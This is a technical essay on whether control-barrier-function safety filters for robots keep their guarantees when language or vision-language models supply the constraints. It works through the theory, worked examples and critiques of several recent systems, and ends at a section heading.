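# Can a robot safety filter guarantee safety when a foundation model supplies its constraints?

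## What a control barrier function guarantees and what it takes as given

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller, which engineers call the nominal controller, may be a learned policy, a path planner or a person with a joystick. The filter checks each command against a description of which situations are safe. It passes harmless commands through unchanged and replaces a dangerous one with the closest command that keeps the robot safe.

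Traditionally an expert writes that description in advance, and it covers geometric rules, such as keeping half a metre from the walls or keeping the gripper above the table. These rules miss hazards that depend on what an object means. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wet floor sign, where the floor near the sign may be dangerous too. Since 2024 researchers have used foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text and images, to supply the missing part of the description. On one tabletop robot, a language model writes the constraints. In other work, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, names the hazards in the robot's camera image. The filter comes with a mathematical proof of safety, but it is not obvious how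 much of that proof still holds when a model that sometimes makes mistakes has written the description.

### The condition and the program

Leslie Lamport introduced safety as a technical notion for computer programs in 1977. Intuitively, it means that bad things do not happen. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to machines that move. In this sense, a robot is safe if a state that starts inside a chosen set never leaves it. Control theorists call this property forward invariance.

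The state x is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed, and the command u is another such list. The theory assumes that the two relate as

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x′ is the rate at which the state changes, f is the motion that happens without any command, and g describes how the command acts. For a wheeled robot that takes velocity commands, f is zero. For a Segway, which falls over if left alone, it is not.

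The designer then describes the safe set with a function h of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. As the robot moves, h rises or falls at the rate h′ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h, so the command has a say in how fast the robot uses up its distance. The filter accepts a command if

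h′ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all on it. If every state has at least one command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function (CBF).

Forward invariance follows from the condition at the edge of the set, where h = 0. The robot would have to cross this edge to leave, but there the condition becomes h′ ≥ 0, so h cannot drop below zero. Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this behaviour on the edge is both necessary and sufficient for a set to be invariant. When α(h) = ch, invariance also follows directly, because the condition integrates to h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−ct), which never becomes negative. The full theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the edge, and that a small change in state change the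 command by at most a proportional amount.

Earlier versions of the theory required h′ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which is also safe but never lets the robot move closer to a hazard. The term α(h) relaxes this requirement. Ames and colleagues report that the relaxed condition is little stricter than necessary, because if any control law can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, then h meets the CBF condition on that set.

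What turns the condition into a filter is a small optimisation problem, which the computer solves anew at each control step:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where k(x) is the nominal command. The cost is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, an easy kind of problem that robots can solve in real time. If k(x) already meets the constraint, the program returns k(x). Otherwise it returns the nearest command that does.

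### A robot on a line

Take a robot that moves along a line at speed u, so that x′ = u, toward a hazard whose edge is at 3 m. Let h = 3 − x and α(h) = 0.5h. Since h′ = −u, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5(3 − x)

Suppose the nominal controller commands a constant 2 m/s. The filter limits the robot to 1.5 m/s at the start, 0.5 m/s at one metre from the hazard, and 5 cm/s at 10 cm. The robot's position follows x(t) = 3 − 3e^(−0.5t), so after ten seconds it is 2 cm from the hazard and still moving forward, but it never reaches it.

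Now suppose the hazard is deleted from the filter's list and nothing else changes. The list still contains a wall at 10 m, so h = 10 − x. The speed limit is then 5 m/s at the start and 3.5 m/s at the 3 m mark. The nominal 2 m/s is below the limit the whole way, so the program returns it unchanged and the robot hits the hazard at full speed after 1.5 seconds. At that moment h is 7, well above zero. The program had a solution at every step and every command met its constraint, so an engineer reading the filter's log afterwards would find nothing wrong.

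### What the theorem needs from outside

The hazard list is one of several inputs that the theorem assumes are correct. The theorem also assumes the right f and g, and *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that CBF guarantees may deteriorate when the robot model is uncertain. It requires the true state x, but a real robot has only an estimate from cameras and wheel encoders. Finally, it treats time as continuous, while real filters recompute the command at intervals (a tenth of a second in Ravichandran and colleagues' system).

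The guarantee also requires a robot that is strong enough to avoid hazards. A robot that brakes at no more than 1 m/s² takes 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so if it is heading for a hazard 1 m away at that speed, it can no longer stop in time. Ames and colleagues therefore distinguish the set of states the designer allows from the smaller set that the robot can actually stay in, and they require the smaller set to lie inside the allowed one. One of their methods fixes an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest clearance that occurs if the robot performs the manoeuvre from x. If f, g and the clearance are all polynomials, a computer can search for a suitable h and certify the containment algebraically.

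The same containment requirement applies when a model defines the set, but nobody can certify it this way. Here S is the true safe set, the states that are in fact safe, and Ŝ is the estimated safe set, the states that the filter treats as safe. In the systems considered here, a chain of learned components produces Ŝ. The VLM generates predicates from the image, each pairing a kind of object with a spatial relation, such as AROUND(wet floor sign). Another component then grounds each predicate by turning it into a region of physical space, for example by finding the sign's pixels and using a depth camera to place them on the floor. Ŝ is what remains after all the dangerous regions are removed.

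The theorem guarantees that a robot starting in Ŝ will stay in Ŝ if every command meets the CBF condition for Ŝ. This guarantee extends to S only if Ŝ lies inside S, and the CBF condition does not refer to S. If Ŝ includes states outside S, the robot may still stay safe, but only because its nominal controller never happens to steer it into those states.

With probabilities the argument looks like this. Suppose the robot leaves S at some time. At that moment it is either outside Ŝ as well, or inside Ŝ and outside S, in which case Ŝ is wrong. The chance that one of two things happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), and so

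P(robot ever leaves S) ≤ P(Ŝ is wrong at some time) + P(robot ever leaves Ŝ)

where "wrong" means that Ŝ contains a state outside S. Control theory works on the last term and, under its assumptions, brings it to zero. The chance that Ŝ is wrong belongs entirely to perception, and a better controller does not lower it.

The chance that Ŝ is wrong at some time during a mission can be much higher than the chance that it is wrong in any one scene. If a model misses a hazard in one scene out of a hundred, and a robot passes through a hundred scenes in a shift, the chance of at least one wrong Ŝ during the shift would be about 63% if the errors were independent. Real errors are not independent, since a sign that is hard to see now will probably be hard to see a second later, and not every wrong Ŝ leads to an accident. But a miss rate that is low per scene can still be useless as a bound on a whole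 mission. The probabilistic guarantee for CORE, the system from Ravichandran and colleagues, also combines its sources of perception risk with a union bound, and tries to keep the total small by relying on repeated observations of the same hazard.

### Omissions and false hazards

A model that supplies constraints can make two kinds of error. It can fail to give a predicate for a real hazard (an omission), or it can give a predicate for a hazard that does not exist (a false hazard).

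Omitting a constraint makes Ŝ too large, and nothing in the filter's calculations indicates the error, as in the example of the robot on the line. The filter checks each command only against the constraints on its list, so it cannot detect a conflict with a missing one.

Some models, such as CORE's VLM, label safe regions as well as unsafe ones. CORE then takes the union of the safe regions and removes the unsafe ones. If such a model labels ON(floor) safe when the floor is wet, Ŝ again contains states outside S. A region wrongly labeled safe therefore counts as an omission, even though the model produced a predicate for it.

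A false hazard makes the estimated safe set Ŝ too small, so the robot usually takes an unnecessary detour or stops where there is no obstacle. In simulations by Ravichandran and colleagues, noise in the depth measurements added false obstacles to the map, which blocked the robot from finishing safe tasks. These failures don't show that a cautious model is a safe one, or that it should simply be tuned to report more hazards.

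That holds as long as the false hazard appears at a distance. If the robot is at x = 2 m on the line and the model suddenly reports a false hazard whose edge is at 1.5 m, then h = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The robot has not moved, but it is now outside its estimated safe set, so the theorem's premise that it starts inside no longer holds. A CBF filter also pushes a robot that is outside the set back toward it. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors may put a real robot slightly over the edge. Here, the condition becomes u ≤ −0.25, so the robot must reverse from the false hazard at 25 cm/s or more.

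Suppose a person also stands behind the robot, so the filter correctly requires x to stay above 1.9 m. This second constraint has h = x − 1.9 = 0.1 and limits reversing to 5 cm/s. No command satisfies both constraints, so the quadratic program has no solution, and the robot's next action depends on what the programmer wrote for that case.

A common remedy is a slack variable, a heavily penalized number that loosens the constraints so that the program always has a solution. But a false hazard can then weaken the protection against a real one. If both constraints carry the same heavy penalty, the solution lies halfway between them, and the robot reverses at 15 cm/s, three times as fast as the constraint that protects the person allows.

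Robots that cannot stop at once have the same problem even when no person is behind them. The robot that needs 2 m to brake from 2 m/s cannot stop in time if a phantom appears 1 m ahead. Its filter may brake as hard as it can, which is harmless on an empty floor but could be dangerous if a forklift is following.

Real hazards that the model identifies late cause the same jump. They are omissions until the model identifies them, and by then the robot may already be among them. CORE's proof assumes that, while the robot is in the safe set, a map update never suddenly classifies its current position as unsafe. To rely on the theorem, a designer has to make this assumption hold, for example with a fast model, a slow robot or a long-range sensor.

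### A margin for imperfect sensing

Control theorists have long known that robots work with estimates. Their standard remedy comes from *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020).

A learned function estimates the robot's state x from a measurement y, such as a camera image. Dean and colleagues assume that, for every measurement, the estimate x̂ is within a known distance ε(y) of x. The filter can evaluate the CBF condition only at x̂, but it must ensure that the condition also holds at the true state, which could be anywhere within ε(y) of x̂.

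To do this it needs to know how much the terms of the condition can change over such a distance. Split h′ into ∇h·f, the part that happens anyway, and (∇h·g)u, the part due to the command. Each of ∇h·f, ∇h·g and α(h) has a Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which it can change per unit of distance in the state. Multiply these constants by ε(y) and the result is the worst possible discrepancy. The tightened condition subtracts it:

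∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + (∇h(x̂)·g(x̂))u − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where a is ε(y) times the sum of the constants for ∇h·f and α(h), and b is ε(y) times the constant for ∇h·g. A command that satisfies this at the estimate satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state. As ε(y) goes to zero the extra term disappears and the ordinary CBF condition comes back.

The term b‖u‖ accounts for error in ∇h·g. This error is multiplied by the command u, so large commands are riskier when their effect is uncertain. Because the term includes the length of u, it makes the constraint a second-order cone constraint and turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and can be solved efficiently.

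On the line the calculation is short. Let the position estimate be off by up to 20 cm. The term ∇h·f is zero and ∇h·g is −1 everywhere, so neither contributes. The term α(h) = 0.5(3 − x) changes by 0.5 per metre, which gives a = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and b = 0. The limit becomes

u ≤ 0.5(3 − x̂) − 0.1

The robot now stops at an estimated 2.8 m. If it is actually 20 cm further along than estimated, it stops exactly at the edge of the hazard. Without the margin, the same error would have let it stop as much as 20 cm inside it.

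The margin does not protect against the deleted hazard. The table gives the speed limit in m/s at several estimated positions after the deletion, when only the wall at 10 m remains.

| Estimated position | Hazard listed | Hazard listed, 20 cm margin | Hazard omitted | Hazard omitted, 20 cm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 m | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 m | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
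| 3 m | 0 | −0.1 (reverse) | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Choosing a larger ε does not solve the problem of a hazard missing from the list, because the error an omission causes has no bound. If the list contains only a wall at 10 m, stopping the robot at 3 m would take a margin of 7 m. But nobody knows where the missing hazard is. It could be at 1 m or 20 cm, and a margin that covered every possibility would fill the whole room and keep the robot from moving. The method of Dean and colleagues handles errors in x, given the right h, but an omission is an error in h. Ravichandran and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that failed detections differ from the state disturbances that measurement-robust barrier functions cover.

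The method works on the problem it was designed for, at least in simulation. Dean and colleagues tested it on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the robust filter did not. They then replaced the offset with a learned estimator, trained on 800 labelled camera images, and got the same result. The largest estimation error on the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter assumed. This did no harm here, but it shows that a learned component can exceed the assumed bound. Dean and colleagues note that safety requires a bound on the error at every point, while most analyses in machine learning concern the average error.

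### What newer work still assumes

The margin can be too strict to satisfy. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that a measurement-robust CBF may not exist even where an ordinary one does. It instead adds a different safety term, which doesn't require the designer to know the size of the error beforehand. The original set then remains invariant under small errors, while larger errors leave a somewhat inflated set invariant, so the robot may enter the hazard by a limited amount. If there are no limits on the command, this version exists whenever an ordinary CBF does.

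When the state is uncertain, there may be no command that satisfies the barrier condition for every state the system could be in. The robot on the line avoids this problem because it always knows which way is back. But suppose a system drifts away from the centre, x′ = x + u, and has to stay between −1 and 1. Take h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, with an estimated position of 0 and an error of up to 1. The condition requires a command of −1 or lower if the true position is 1, and +1 or higher if it is −1, so no single command works for both. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) use this example in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, then simulate a two-dimensional system in which the robust filter itself steers the state into a region where no safe command exists. Their remedy adds further barrier functions that keep the system out of such regions. It covers systems with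 a single command input of unlimited size, and it still assumes the correct h and a bounded set that is guaranteed to contain the true state.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, try to learn such a guaranteed set from data when a neural network handles perception. They test this on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps its lane, using one network to detect the vehicle ahead and another to find the lane markings. They collect about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs in different weather, then train a further network to take an output and produce a set of states that could have caused it. While driving, the system picks the riskiest state in the set and acts as though it were the true one.

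The method provably keeps the car safe if the true state always lies in the inferred set, a property called conformance. The proof also assumes that experts have named the environmental factors that matter, such as fog and rain, and that the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

The last assumption held in all 54 scenarios tested. With the learned perception alone, 45 of the 54 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and increased travel time by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, according to the logs, conformance had failed. On test data, the inferred set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires it to do so at every step of a drive.

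This is honest and useful work, and the theorem failed where the paper said it would. But the state already includes the distance to the car ahead, and the definition of unsafe already includes a collision with that car. The method corrects a wrong distance to a known object. It could not help with a pedestrian whom nobody had put into the state, because there would be no distance to correct.

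## A tabletop robot whose constraints are written by a language model

A robot arm should not carry a full cup of water over a laptop, but a filter that only checks for collisions would allow it because the air above the laptop is empty. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2025), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues built a filter that blocks such motions. They used a seven-joint Franka FR3 arm, steered by a person at a keyboard or by a simple motion controller. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, supplies the constraints beyond collision avoidance.

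### From camera images to a forbidden column

Before the arm moves, a camera that records colour and depth takes 50 to 200 pictures of the table from known positions. A segmentation model cuts each picture into objects, and the depth readings turn each object into a cloud of 3D points. CLIP, a model that represents images and words as comparable lists of numbers, then produces a list for each object. The software compares this list with those for the 200 object names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and picks the closest name, so that a laptop, for example, becomes a point cloud labelled "laptop".

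GPT-4o receives text rather than the pictures: a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper, the name of one other object and a few worked examples. It then classifies a particular relation between the two objects, such as above, under or around, as safe or unsafe. The software repeats the question for every object and every relation. For the cup of water and the laptop, GPT-4o classifies "above" as unsafe. If the map has missed an object, the software doesn't ask GPT-4o about it, and if the map has mislabelled one, the question contains the wrong name.

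To ground the answer, the software copies the laptop's point cloud, places the copy higher than the robot can reach, and fits a smooth closed shape around both. The shape is a superquadric, a family that ranges from ellipsoids to boxes with rounded edges. In coordinates centred on the shape, it has the formula

g = ((x/a)^(2/ε₂) + (y/b)^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + (z/c)^(2/ε₁)

where a, b and c are its half-lengths and the two ε values set how box-like it is. The value of g is below 1 inside the shape, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside, so h = g − 1 can serve as a control barrier function. A laptop is a poor fit for one such shape, so Brunke and colleagues fit its screen and its keyboard separately.

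The filter solves a quadratic program 30 times a second to turn the operator's command into joint velocities that satisfy the CBF condition for this column. The program also includes constraints on collisions with objects, collisions of the arm with itself, and the joints' range and speed.

The software builds the map beforehand, and the test scenes were static apart from the object in the gripper. If somebody slid the laptop 30 cm to the left after the mapping, the column would stay where it was.

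### Region, caution and pose

Besides unsafe relations, GPT-4o outputs whether the robot should be cautious near an object and whether it may rotate what it is holding.

A "caution" answer makes α smaller, so the robot has to approach the boundary more slowly. In one demonstration the normal function was α(h) = h² and the cautious one was a quarter of that. If a column has a half-width of 20 cm and both ε values are 0.5, the normal speed limit for a cup approaching the middle of one side is about 24 cm/s at 10 cm from the surface and 0.8 cm/s at 2 cm. Caution lowers these limits to 6 cm/s and 0.2 cm/s. The column is the same in both cases, so if GPT-4o doesn't output "caution" when it should, the cup arrives faster but still doesn't pass over the laptop.

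The pose constraint is weaker. Brunke and colleagues first write it as a hard limit on how far the gripper may turn from its orientation at pick-up. In the implementation they replace the limit with a cost, because a hard limit would more often leave the program without a solution. The program now trades rotation against obedience to the operator. In a simplified case with a single rotation rate u, an operator's command c and a weight w, it minimises

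(u − c)² + wu²

and the solution is u = c/(1 + w). A weight of 3 removes three quarters of the rotation, and no finite weight removes all of it. On the real arm, the median rotation speed with a cup of water was 75% lower than with a dry sponge. That probably spills less water, but there is no invariant set behind it. The theorem keeps the cup out of the column above the laptop and says nothing about whether the cup stays upright.

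### How often GPT-4o omits a constraint

Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o's constraint writing separately from the robot, using a set of just over 50 correct constraints that they had compiled. The set included objects and scenes absent from the robot experiments. They compared a single prompt asking for all constraints at once with separate prompts for each object and relation. Recall is the share of the correct constraints that GPT-4o reported, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of its reported constraints that were correct.

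| Prompting | Precision | Recall | Omitted, per 50 real hazards | False hazards, per 50 real hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 29% | 78% | 11 | about 95 |
| Separate prompts | 60% | 99% | 0 or 1 | about 33 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Separate prompts are clearly better on both measures, although two in five of the constraints they produce still forbid something harmless. Each false "above" constraint blocks the whole column of space over an object, up to the limit of the robot's reach.

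The 99% figure is optimistic if it includes examples from the validation part of the dataset, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on those examples. This is a sensible way to write a prompt, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show how well the prompt works on new examples.

The sample is also small. With 50 constraints, a single run can give a recall of 98% or 100% but not 99%, so the figure may be an average over several runs. If GPT-4o missed one constraint in 50, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 89.4% to 99.9%. Even with no misses, the lower end would be 92.9%. The interval also assumes that the 50 constraints are a random sample of what the robot will meet in use, which is rarely true of a hand-made list.

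A robot needs every constraint in a scene, so these differences compound as the number of constraints grows. If a scene requires ten constraints and GPT-4o's misses are independent, the chance that it omits at least one is 1 − r¹⁰, where r is its recall.

| Recall per constraint | Chance of at least one omission among ten |
|---|---|
| 78% (one prompt) | 92% |
| 89.4% (low end of the interval) | 67% |
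| 99% (separate prompts) | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Treating the misses as independent is a simplification, but dependence between them cannot raise the chance of an omission above 10%. This follows from the union bound for ten constraints with a 1% miss rate each. If the misses always occurred together, the chance would fall to 1%, but the robot would then lack all ten constraints.

If misses are independent, recall would have to be 99.9% to reduce the chance of a miss to 1% per scene. Showing that recall with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test constraints with no misses, roughly sixty times as many as Brunke and colleagues had. The test also gives GPT-4o correct object names. On the robot, those names depend on the camera, segmentation and labelling, and each of these steps can miss a hazard before GPT-4o writes the constraints.

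### Asking more than once

Brunke and colleagues also query the model repeatedly and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether GPT-4o misses the same hazards each time. Suppose its recall on single queries is 90%. If it has a one-in-ten chance of missing each hazard on any query, a majority vote over five independent answers misses a hazard only 0.9% of the time. If it always misses the same tenth of the hazards, voting changes nothing. Average recall is 90% in both cases, so a designer can't tell from the benchmark figure which one applies.

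Voting can also make things worse. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analysed questions with two possible answers, such as safe or unsafe. More votes help if a single answer is right more than half the time, and hurt if it is right less than half the time. If GPT-4o reports a particular hazard in 40% of queries, a majority of five reports it in only 32%. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave a small language model hard science questions and took 64 votes on each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions.

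Language models often repeat the same error every time they answer a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. Sometimes all 15 repeated the error. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more that recurred in all 15. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes how correlated errors reduce the value of repeated votes. It gives the effective number of votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones.

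Newer models that reason before they answer have the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question matched more often with reasoning on. The models were also wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little. The questions all came from exams and quizzes, so the results don't measure how often GPT-4o misses the same hazard twice. They are still a good reason not to estimate that rate by multiplying its miss rate by itself.

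The evidence conflicts on whether a second, different model would help. Tan and colleagues found that, on questions where one model repeated its error in every sample, a model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

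A safety filter can add a constraint whenever any one of several answers reports a hazard. With five independent queries, this rule raises a 40% chance of reporting a real hazard to 92%. It also raises a 10% chance of reporting a false hazard to 41%, and many of the robot's reported hazards are already false, since precision is 60%. If every answer omits a hazard, combining the answers does not recover it.

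### Zero violations, but of which constraints?

Operators steered the real arm through 40 trajectories with each of three methods, five for each combination of scene and held object. Brunke and colleagues measured the share of time steps with any constraint violation.

| Objects on the table | In the gripper | No filter | Geometry-only filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
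| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The filter held its constraints at every time step (last column). This is an achievement, because a barrier condition can fail in many ways in practice with a seven-joint arm, a keyboard operator and a map from a depth camera.

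However, the experiment scored the filters against the same constraints the semantic filter had received. If GPT-4o had returned no constraint for the cup and the books, the semantic filter would still have scored 0%, as in the example of the robot on the line, and the geometry-only filter would have scored 0% instead of 65% on the same five trajectories. The experiment therefore tests enforcement (whether the robot obeys the constraints on its list) but not completeness (whether the list contains every constraint the scene requires).

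The 0% is therefore evidence that the robot stays in Ŝ. The only evidence that Ŝ lies inside S is the test on just over 50 constraints. A closed-loop test of completeness would need to count violations against a second list of constraints, written by people who hadn't seen GPT-4o's answers.

Another weakness of a violation count is that an arm that never moves also scores 0%. Brunke and colleagues partly address this with a pick-and-place demonstration on a table with 17 objects. The arm carried a dry sponge over a laptop and then carried a cup of water slowly around it, so the filter still lets the robot work.

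In a workshop paper of the same title, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the filter to a kitchen and used learned policies as the nominal controller. The five hazards included a spray can on a stove, a fork near a power strip and a metal cup in a microwave. Their evidence is again the value of h, which comes from the filter's own constraints. The microwave example also shows a limit of filtering in general. The policy's task is to put the cup inside, so a filter that forbids the inside of the microwave can only hold the arm back while the policy keeps commanding it to move inside.

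### Rejecting the task first

Refusing such a task at the start would be better. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model the instruction and a picture of the scene, and the model first decides whether to reject the task. They object that the language model in Brunke and colleagues' filter reasons only over labels, so it cannot use anything the labels leave out.

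If the model accepts the task, it names pairs of objects and the spatial relation each pair must avoid. For the coffee cup, it returns the cup, the laptop, the words "spill hazard" and the relation "avoid above". It responds by calling predefined functions, one for rejecting the task and others for the relations to avoid, so it can choose only from these options.

The software then finds both objects in the image, uses depth to place them in space, and extends the laptop's points upward into a pillar. Instead of fitting a superquadric, it counts the points in each small cube of space and smooths the counts into a density ρ. From this it computes

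Γ = 1 + ln(ρ_ref/ρ)/κ

where ρ_ref is a reference density for the surface of the hazard and κ sets how far the field reaches. Γ is 1 on the surface, less inside and more outside, much like g for a superquadric. The system evaluates Γ at the centre, the corners and the face centres of a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, so the rim of the cup counts as well as the gripper. An obstacle-avoidance method, rather than a CBF program, then bends the robot's path. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues adapt this method from collisions between convex objects and prove no guarantee for the new use.

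They do report how often seven models miss hazards, both with an ordinary prompt and with the functions. A false rejection is a refusal of a task the robot could have done safely.

| Model | Misses, prompt | Misses, functions | False rejections, prompt | False rejections, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 25.6% | 9.3% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
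| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

The functions greatly help GPT-4o, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues chose for the robot because GPT-6 costs more than four times as much. But the functions raise the miss rate of four of the seven models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rises from the lowest in the table to 23.6%. A designer who switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure the miss rate again. If hazards are missed independently, a 7.5% miss rate gives a 54% chance of missing at least one of ten hazards, and GPT-6's 3.8% gives a 32% chance.

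GPT-4o did better at deciding which tasks to refuse. With the picture and the functions, it refused the dangerous tasks in all 96 runs, and refused none of the 93 runs with a preventable hazard or the 90 harmless ones. The 96 refusals alone are weak evidence that it can tell dangerous tasks from others, because every variant tested achieved the same result, including one that received only the instruction and also refused 63 of the 93 preventable cases. The absence of unnecessary refusals is more impressive, but the runs are variations on nine scenarios, three of each kind, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle a new scenario.

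The motion test comes closer to testing completeness than the one with 40 trajectories. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues built each scene around a hazard they had chosen. If they also counted violations against that hazard, as the set-up suggests, then an omission lowers the score. The scores are lower than in the 40-trajectory test. In simulation, the robot finished the task without a violation in 80% of runs when it had to open a drawer near a plant, 60% when it carried a cup past a laptop and 58% when it moved a dripping steak. On a real arm, none of the ten runs had a violation, but one failed to finish the task.

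## AEGIS, which asks a model to name one hazard per scene

AEGIS uses only one hazard per scene, whereas GPT-4o judged every object in turn on the tabletop robot. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places this filter behind a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The VLA is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. It moves a robot arm competently but often knocks over objects unrelated to its task. AEGIS corrects the network's commands without changing the network itself. It addresses only collisions, not hazards such as water above a laptop.

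### From one name to one ellipsoid

At the start of a task, a VLM (GLM-4.5V) receives the instruction, a camera image and a prompt to name the single most critical obstacle. It must reply with only a name that gives a colour and a type, such as "red milk carton", preferably from a predefined list. Limiting the reply to one name makes the filter less likely to treat the object the robot must pick up as an obstacle. It also gives the filter's quadratic program only one constraint, so constraints from two hazards can never conflict.

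Because the prompt asks for only one hazard, the answer leaves out at least one in any scene with two or more, however good the model is. If the model names the wrong object, every later step works on that object.

GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text phrase, then draws candidate boxes in the image, and the software keeps only the box with the highest confidence. If two red milk cartons are on the table, one of them gets no protection, and it may be the one in the arm's way.

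The software uses depth readings from two cameras to convert the contents of the box into 3D points. The rectangular box also contains some of the table and background, so the software removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses that cluster.

Whether discarding the farthest 20% of points matters depends on the object's shape. For a cylindrical bottle 20 cm tall and 6 cm wide, with points spread evenly over its side, the rule removes the points in the top and bottom 2 cm. The fitted ellipsoid still covers nearly all of the bottle because it bulges beyond the remaining points, and only the rims stick out, by about 5 mm. But if a frying pan's handle accounts for 15% of the points and lies farthest from the centre, the rule deletes the whole handle.

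A second ellipsoid, with half-lengths of 6, 11 and 12 cm, represents the gripper. The function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the program keeps it positive with α(h) = 10h. In the simulation, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s, so in a head-on approach at that speed the filter doesn't change the command until 10h drops below 0.2, at a gap of 2 cm. If the fitted ellipsoid ends 3 cm inside the object's real surface, a gripper that fills its own ellipsoid hits the object before the filter corrects any command.

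The forearm and elbow have no ellipsoid. The gripper's ellipsoid has a fixed size, so a large object in the gripper can stick out of it.

### What the proof covers

Hu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the hazard is identified accurately, the points are filtered precisely, and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. For one gripper and one obstacle, these conditions amount to Ŝ lying inside S. Every error in the chain above either violates one of these conditions or involves something the theorem does not cover, and none of these errors changes anything in the quadratic program.

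The paper's introduction describes the result as "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees". At most, the method guarantees that the gripper's ellipsoid will not enter the fitted ellipsoid, provided that it starts outside and the arm moves as commanded. The control half of the argument looks sound, because although the filter recomputes its command only 20 times a second, its condition lets the gap shrink by at most half per step when the gripper moves straight toward a fixed obstacle. But the guarantee does not cover a second obstacle or a collision with the forearm, even if the cameras and the VLM make no mistakes.

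Hu and colleagues also plot h during a task. It stays positive, and they take this as confirmation that the filter turns perception into physical safety. As with the tabletop arm, h measures the distance to the filter's own ellipsoid, so it would stay positive even if the ellipsoid were around the wrong object.

### Collision rates on SafeLIBERO

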